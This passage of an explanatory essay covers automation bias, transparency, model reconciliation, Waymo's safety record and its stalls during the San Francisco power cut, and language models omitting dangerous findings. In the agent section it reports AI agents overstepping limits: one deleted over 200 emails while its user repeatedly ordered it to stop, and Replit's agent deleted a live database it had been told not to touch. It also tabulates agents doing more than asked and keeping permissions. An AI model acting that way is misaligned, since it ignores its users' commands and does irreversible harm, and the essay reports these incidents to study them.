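Later work has tried gentler versions. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, a review, reports that removing information for only about a fifth of a second can break perseveration, and that yellow chevrons pulsing once a second can redirect attention. Another method shows the operator a short video of the action needed. Dehais, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2015), in *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation*, look for real-time solutions in the cockpit.

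Interrupting the operator is a good idea only if the alert is correct. In the experiment, the battery was low, and the participants lost the video for four seconds while the robot was standing still. On Lion Air flight 610, a similar alert triggered by the faulty sensor would have covered part of the captain's display to warn him that the nose was too high, hiding evidence that could have revealed the error.

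### How much should a machine reveal?

Researchers use "transparency" to mean how well an operator can see what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors*. In one of them, a study of a nuclear power plant, operators supervised the automation better when they could see which of its components were running, how these worked and how they affected one another.

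More information also gives people more to read. Vu and colleagues find that people tend not to examine data thoroughly and don't always interpret it correctly. Working with automation can at first take more mental effort than working without it, although the effort falls as people learn. Presenting the relevant information clearly can also reduce it. Koen van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) reviewed experiments on transparency in safety-critical work and found that it generally improved situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload. Extra workload therefore seems to be more a risk of poor design than an unavoidable effect of transparency.

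It is hard to decide beforehand what information will be relevant. A summary is easy to use while everything is normal, but as Lee and Seppelt point out, it may leave out the detail an operator needs to recognise a failure. Similarly, when paper-mill operators moved from the factory floor into control rooms, they lost the vibrations, sounds and smells that many of them had relied on. Nobody had designed these as feedback, so it would have been easy to leave them out of the new displays.

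*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes that the machine should adjust what it explains, and when. The proposal is based on 100 studies of autonomous ships, whose operators may have to take over remotely from the shore. The machine would estimate the operator's state and hold back detail when the operator was likely to be overloaded. This is reasonable, but it adds another automated system that can be wrong. The machine would have to infer overload from indirect signs such as eye movements or brain activity, and might withhold a fact just when the operator needed it.

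Transparency also doesn't make people agree with what they see. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, argues that air traffic controllers may reject a system's advice because its reasoning differs from theirs, not only because the reasoning is hidden. A clearer display would show these controllers more precisely where they disagree with the system.

### Model reconciliation

Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues have developed a formal way to choose what to explain. It assumes that a plan seems strange when the person's model of the machine and its task differs from the machine's own. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) gives the example of a robot that has to tuck in its arm before it can move. A person who doesn't know this sees tucking as a pointless extra step. The explanation supplies only this missing condition, and the robot's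 plan is then the best one available according to the person's model too.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the general definition. Let Mᴿ be the robot's model, Mᴴ the person's idea of that model, and π\* a plan with the lowest cost in Mᴿ. An explanation is a set of changes, E, that makes π\* a lowest-cost plan in the person's updated model too:

cost(π\*, Mᴴ + E) = the lowest cost of any plan in Mᴴ + E

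Several sets of changes to a person's model may make the automation's plan optimal in that model. An empirical study, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), distinguishes three kinds of explanation. A **model patch** gives the person every difference between their model and the automation's. A **plan patch** gives only the differences that concern actions in the plan, which shows that the plan can work but not that it is the best. A **minimally complete explanation** gives the smallest set of changes that makes the plan optimal in the person's model.

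Suppose an airline's planning tool recommends a northern route, but the flight's dispatcher would have chosen the direct one. The dispatcher expects the direct route to take 100 minutes, the northern route 120 and a southern route 115. The tool has data on three delays that the dispatcher doesn't know about. Closed airspace adds 30 minutes to the direct route, a headwind adds 20 to the southern route, and a queue on the taxiway adds 5 to all three.

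| What the tool explains | Direct | North | South | Best route for the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 120 | 115 | Direct |
| Queue | 105 | 125 | 120 | Direct |
| Closed airspace | 130 | 120 | 115 | South |
| Headwind | 100 | 120 | 135 | Direct |
| Closed airspace and headwind | 130 | 120 | 135 | North |
| All three | 135 | 125 | 140 | North |

The minimally complete explanation consists of the closed airspace and the headwind. The tool can leave out the queue, which is real but doesn't affect the choice. A plan patch would include only the queue, because no other fact concerns the northern route, and the dispatcher would still prefer to fly direct.

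This is a sensible way to keep explanations short. It defines "relevant" exactly, at least for one decision, and accounts for the alternatives the person has in mind, but the definition doesn't refer to the actual world.

### When the machine's model is the wrong one

Now suppose the dispatcher has been watching the weather radar and expects a storm to reach the northern route, adding 40 minutes. The tool relies on a forecast that puts the storm elsewhere. The dispatcher is right about the storm, and the tool is right about the airspace and the headwind. Leaving out the queue, the times are:

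| | Direct | North | South | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher's model before the explanation | 100 | 160 | 115 | Direct |
| Tool's model | 130 | 120 | 135 | North |
| Dispatcher's model after the explanation | 130 | 120 | 135 | North |
| Actual times | 130 | 160 | 135 | Direct |

To make the northern route look best, the tool now has to change three of the dispatcher's beliefs, including the true one about the storm. If the dispatcher accepts the explanation, the two models match and the flight takes 160 minutes. Without the explanation, the dispatcher would have correctly chosen the direct route, which takes 130 minutes, despite two errors in the original model.

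Users can also inform the machine. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) distinguishes changing the machine's model from model reconciliation, which aims to change the user's. In one method it describes, users add their own constraints to the machine's planning problem and compare the new solution with the old one. If the dispatcher could correct the tool in turn by entering the storm into it, the tool would recalculate the northern route at 160 minutes and recommend the direct one.

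This is the mutual directability that Klein and colleagues ask for, and it depends on whether the designers provided a way to enter the correction. The dispatcher can enter a storm if weather is one of the tool's variables, but the crew at Warsaw had no way to enter the fact that they had landed.

### The flight-planning experiments

Experiments with a real planning tool suggest that people accept poor plans in this way. In the 1990s, Philip Smith, Elaine McCoy and Charles Layton asked airline pilots and dispatchers to reroute flights around bad weather, and compared different versions of the tool. In one version, users sketched routes on a map and the computer calculated the consequences, such as the fuel each route would need. In others, the computer also proposed routes, either on request or automatically.

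Lee and Seppelt explain that the tool was brittle because it treated weather forecasts as certain. An experienced planner might prefer a longer route that left room to escape if a storm moved. The tool did not count this as an advantage, so in some situations the route it proposed was a poor one. People who saw the proposal were more likely to choose the poor route than those who had to sketch their own.

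The users were professionals who could see the weather and try out alternatives. But the machine's proposal seems to have influenced how they assessed the situation, and they then judged the proposal against that assessment. The usual safeguard of having a person review the machine's recommendation is therefore weaker than it looks, because the reviewer's errors are no longer independent of the machine's.

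Psychologists call the general tendency automation bias. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term, describe it as using an automated cue in place of one's own careful search for information. It produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, as in the flight-planning experiments, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation has given no warning. Automation bias is closely related to complacency, which Gouraud (2017) attributes to blind reliance on a system whose competence the operator overestimates.

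The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995 shows how long an error of omission can last. The ship lost its GPS signal, and the navigation system began estimating its position from speed and heading alone. The electronic chart still showed the ship on its intended course when it was miles off. According to Lee and Seppelt, the crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours. They did not act on signs from other boats, lights on the shore or a change in the colour of the water. They discovered the failure when the ship ran aground.

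Throughout that time, the crew and the automation had the same position, interpretation and goal. They were not in conflict under any of the definitions in use, and a monitor that measured their disagreement would have read zero, even though the evidence that could have saved the ship was outside the window.

A better display of the GPS failure would probably have helped the crew, but making displays more persuasive in general could do harm. Lee and Seppelt report that people's trust in automation sometimes depends on features unrelated to how well it works, such as the screen's colours and layout. Trust also changes slowly, so an operator may go on relying on a system after its performance has dropped. To catch the machine's errors, operators need evidence that doesn't come from the machine's own model, and it may be better to have them make their own assessment before they see its recommendation.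 Making that assessment takes time, which a dispatcher planning a flight usually has but a pilot close to the ground does not.

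## Do systems that learn avoid the problem?

Systems that learn avoid part of the problem. They can respond sensibly to situations that nobody described in a rule, and some accept instructions in ordinary language. But their training and instructions still limit what they take into account, and engineers can't look up those limits as they can a written rule.

Wiener's warning about literal-minded machines covered only machines that can't learn. Automation researchers have mostly studied such machines, which follow fixed rules that engineers wrote for a well-specified task. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) points out that current AI systems instead derive their processing from data. These systems can adapt to different users and to variations of a task.

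### What learning changes

A car maker could replace the weight sensor behind a seat-belt warning with a camera and a neural network. A neural network is a program that adjusts many internal numbers during training until its answers fit the examples. After training on enough pictures of occupied and empty seats, the network would probably recognise a shopping bag as a bag, even though nobody had written a rule about shopping bags.

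Ordinary language helps in a different way, by letting people tell a system things its designers left out. Schrills and Franke give the example of an algorithm that predicts from health data what resources an emergency patient will need. The staff know that a patient who doesn't speak the local language will need more. If the designers of a rule-bound system didn't include the patient's language, the staff have no way to enter it. They could type it into a system built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text.

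The argument against is that the same camera still relies on a stand-in, which is now whatever pattern went with occupied seats in the training pictures. If every passenger in those pictures sat upright, the network may miss one who is asleep under a coat. An engineer can read a weight sensor's threshold and consider what else weighs that much, but can't find a comparable threshold in the network's numbers.

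Schrills and Franke argue that AI extends the findings of automation research without invalidating them. A person may struggle to predict when an automatic heating system will switch on, and a neural network makes this harder because its workings are opaque. Their argument is conceptual, and other researchers have yet to test it.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a driver, are a good test because there is now a large record of how they perform. Waymo's cars use learned software, but they also follow rules set by the company and can call on remote staff, so their record doesn't show the effect of learning alone.

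That record is good. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It compares the cars with human drivers of the same types of vehicle on the same types of road in the same places. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles with a reported injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common than with human drivers. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, summarised in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury.

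An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, reached a similar result. The study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo also had fewer insurance claims than the overall driving population, with 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

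The 68% figure depends on which robotaxi crashes the IIHS researchers thought a human driver would have reported. They had to judge this because the data came from 2021 to 2024, when companies still had to report even minor scrapes, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. They chose 22% of the 736 crashes they examined across all companies. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would have been 36%. The result also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

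Waymo's record also does not apply to other driving systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track. It had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate.

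Crash rates support the claim that a system with learned parts can handle a great variety of ordinary traffic. They are much weaker evidence of how it handles situations its designers did not expect, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure will rarely crash.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer.

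The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together the two filings give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | First traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, where a Waymo car is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
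| 5:28 p.m. | City staff ask Waymo to move a stalled car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | City receives the largest number of reports about the cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the Commission's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases.

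Waymo adds that not all the stops were at dark lights, since some cars were stuck in traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark lights. Even if every stop had been at a dark light, the crossings would outnumber the stops by more than four to one.

The stops still did harm. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, and stalled cars got in the way of fire crews on two calls. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA thinks its records undercount the incidents because city staff were too busy to write them all down. It also says the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

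Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car, which then acts like the robot in the off-switch game, deferring to a person when it is unsure. But it depends on a person being free to answer. Suppose 800 cars each send a request every 20 minutes, or 40 requests a minute in total, and the remote staff can answer only 20 a minute. The queue then grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request will take another ten to reach the front. With 300 cars, the staff would receive only 15 requests a minute and no lasting queue would form. These numbers are invented, since Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car.

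Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when it had just begun deploying its cars, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. The rule for dark lights was right, but the company's assumptions about its own fleet had gone out of date. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management. That seems fair, although a car waiting indefinitely in a junction is also the result of a design decision.

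A person driving through the city would have seen dark windows and street after street without lights, and would not have needed to settle the question again at every junction. Waymo can now give its cars that context by marking a region as having a blackout, which lets them proceed with fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark lights suddenly increase. After the blackout, people at Waymo, rather than the cars themselves, identified the missing variable and added it, much as engineers would for a rule-bound system, though they could send the change to the whole fleet at once.

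California now also requires companies to report each "immobilization", including whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of their cars stalled together. The Department of Motor Vehicles had previously learned of stalled cars from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The definition of immobilization covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away, so it would leave out more than 1,500 of the stops during the power cut.

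### When AI agents act for people

Robotaxis do one job, while AI agents built on language models take on open-ended tasks such as writing and running code, sorting email or buying things. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how such agents and people fail together. They searched two public repositories of AI incidents, checked 950 candidates against the original news reports, and kept 695.

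They sorted the failures into 12 kinds and divided the incidents by autonomy. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each step. At high autonomy, the agent takes the lead, and the user only delegates, approves or observes. There were 453 incidents at low autonomy and 242 at high, and an incident could count under several kinds of failure:

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
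| User doesn't know it is an AI, or what role it has | 63 | 25 |
| User can't tell where information comes from | 184 | 40 |
| User can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| User can't easily pause or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| Agent does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| Error is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
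| Attempt to stop the agent or hand over fails | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Agent's behaviour drifts over time | 43 | 13 |
| Agent keeps or extends permissions beyond their purpose | 16 | 28 |
| User comes to depend on the agent | 49 | 5 |

All 12 kinds occur at both levels, but they take different forms. A more autonomous system works longer between the points where the user is involved. A user can still reject a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent that makes the same mistake in the middle of a long task may have changed files or spent money before the user hears about it.

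A senior safety researcher at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw begin to delete her email. She used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it continued until she got to her computer and shut it down. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. She perceived the situation correctly and knew what she wanted, but like the pilots at Warsaw, she found that the controls at hand did not work.

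The counts can't show how common each kind of failure is. The repositories get most of their incidents from the press, which favours severe harm, consumer products and stories in English, and rarely hears about mistakes that a company catches internally. Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. The high-autonomy cases are also mostly recent, so some of the differences may be due to newer products rather than greater autonomy.

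Two levels of autonomy are too few for some purposes. An agent counts as highly autonomous whether its user approves the plan before it starts or sees only a summary at the end, though only the first user could have prevented the harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the reports lacked the detail for a finer scale. They also developed their 12 categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy cases, which makes it less surprising that the high-autonomy cases fitted them too. Because the study had no comparison group of rule-bound systems, it can't show whether learning makes such failures more or less likely.

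### Hazards outside the task

Many of these agents had misread what the user wanted. A different problem arises when an AI system does exactly what the user asked and leaves out something urgent. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested this with 64 invented radiology cases. Each described a nodule in the lung together with a second, more dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four language models received every case with three different instructions:

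- **Open:** report all clinically significant findings.
- **Focused:** provide a detailed work-up of the nodule.
- **Strict:** report only the nodule and mention nothing else.

The table gives the share of cases in which each model reported the dangerous finding:

| Model | Open | Focused | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | About 100% | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | About 100% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 100% | 48% | 0% |
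| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 100% | 53% | 0% |

The models completed the nodule work-up about nine times in ten, so they weren't simply failing at the task. Shin found a similar pattern with images. GPT-4o never mentioned a yellow star that Shin had pasted onto the lung when it was told to count pairs of ribs, but it nearly always did when told to describe everything. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the hazards were more conspicuous.

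Shin also tried three larger models on 24 of the radiology cases. GPT-5 never reported the second finding under the narrower instructions, although only 9 of its answers to the focused instruction were usable. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83% to 96%, and in 96% even when the instruction forbade any safety warning. Learning from data therefore does not inevitably lead to omission, and how a company trains its model may matter more than the model's size.

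One objection is that a model told to report only the nodule was just following instructions when it left out other findings. Shin replies that people miss things for the same reason. In a well-known experiment, viewers who had to count basketball passes failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. But those viewers mostly hadn't noticed the gorilla, whereas Shin measured only what the models reported, not what they had detected. Under the strict instruction, a model that detected something else was still told not to report it. The focused instruction provides better evidence because it doesn't forbid mentioning other findings, and a human radiologist who saw a collapsed lung would be expected to mention it.

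This resembles a rule applied literally, in that the answer fits the task as stated, but the statement left out what mattered most. The cause is different, though. The A320's landing test did not use the radio altitude at all, so no instruction from the pilots could have made it do so. The language models had the dangerous finding in their input and reported it when asked a broader question. A better instruction can solve the problem with the language models, provided that the user suspects there is something else to ask about.

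A second model can help when the user doesn't. Shin had one check GPT-4o mini's narrow reports against the original descriptions for omissions. It recovered the missing finding in all 24 cases and raised 3 false alerts in 24 other cases that contained no second danger. The results are promising, but the test was small, Shin wrote the scenarios alone, and language models judged the answers with only spot checks by a person. Real scans would be harder because the reviewer would have to find the danger in an image rather than in a sentence that already describes it.

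### Rules and learned models compared

Neither kind of system is better on every point that matters for a conflict with its operator:

| | Rule-bound system | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability of errors | The same readings produce the same error | A small change in the input or wording may change the result |
| Noticing a poor fit | Only through checks that designers have added | Can register uncertainty, but not dependably |
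| Formal checking | A computer can search a simplified model completely | Engineers mostly rely on samples of test cases |
| Redirection | Dependable where designers have provided a control | Flexible, but an instruction may not hold |

Repeatable errors are easier to diagnose. Once investigators know the rule that held back the A320's brakes, they can say which other landings would have the same result. Errors in learned systems can be harder to reproduce. Shin's models went from reporting nearly every danger to missing most of them after one sentence changed. But a fleet that runs the same software can still repeat a mistake. CBT News reports that Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after Texas officials found its cars illegally passing stopped school buses.

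During the power cut, a learned system flagged its own reading of a situation as doubtful and sent a query, which the A320's landing test could not do. Learned systems don't always do this when they should. The software in Uber's test car repeatedly relabelled the same pedestrian without slowing the car. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a woman whom a human driver had knocked into its path. According to the California State Assembly paper, the robotaxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged her 20 feet.

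Rule-based systems have their clearest advantage in formal checking. A model checker can cover every sequence in a small description of an autopilot, but nobody can list all the situations that a driving network distinguishes, so engineers test a sample of them. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, for instance, estimates a system's accident rate from 118 selected cases of 15 seconds each. Liu and colleagues found previously unknown unsafe scenarios by sampling, but a sample can't rule out others.

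The rules around a learned component can still be checked. In a Petri net of Waymo's confirmation procedure, the transition that lets a car proceed would need a token from the remote staff. An analyst who included the number of staff could have found the state in which hundreds of cars wait at once, without knowing how a car recognises an unlit traffic light.

A learned system that understands language is easier to redirect in ways its designers did not plan for. The crew at Nagoya needed an obscure sequence of selections to leave go-around mode, and an agent that understood "we want to land" would have spared them that. But the instruction may have no more force than any other text the agent receives. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database after he had told it not to change anything. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent weighs a typed prohibition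 against its other instructions but can't cross a real boundary. Withholding the agent's permission to delete the database would have been such a boundary.

The person who needs to redirect the system may not be its user. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals when a robotaxi is in their way. If those fail, they speak to the company through the car's external microphone. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they may release it for a firefighter to drive.
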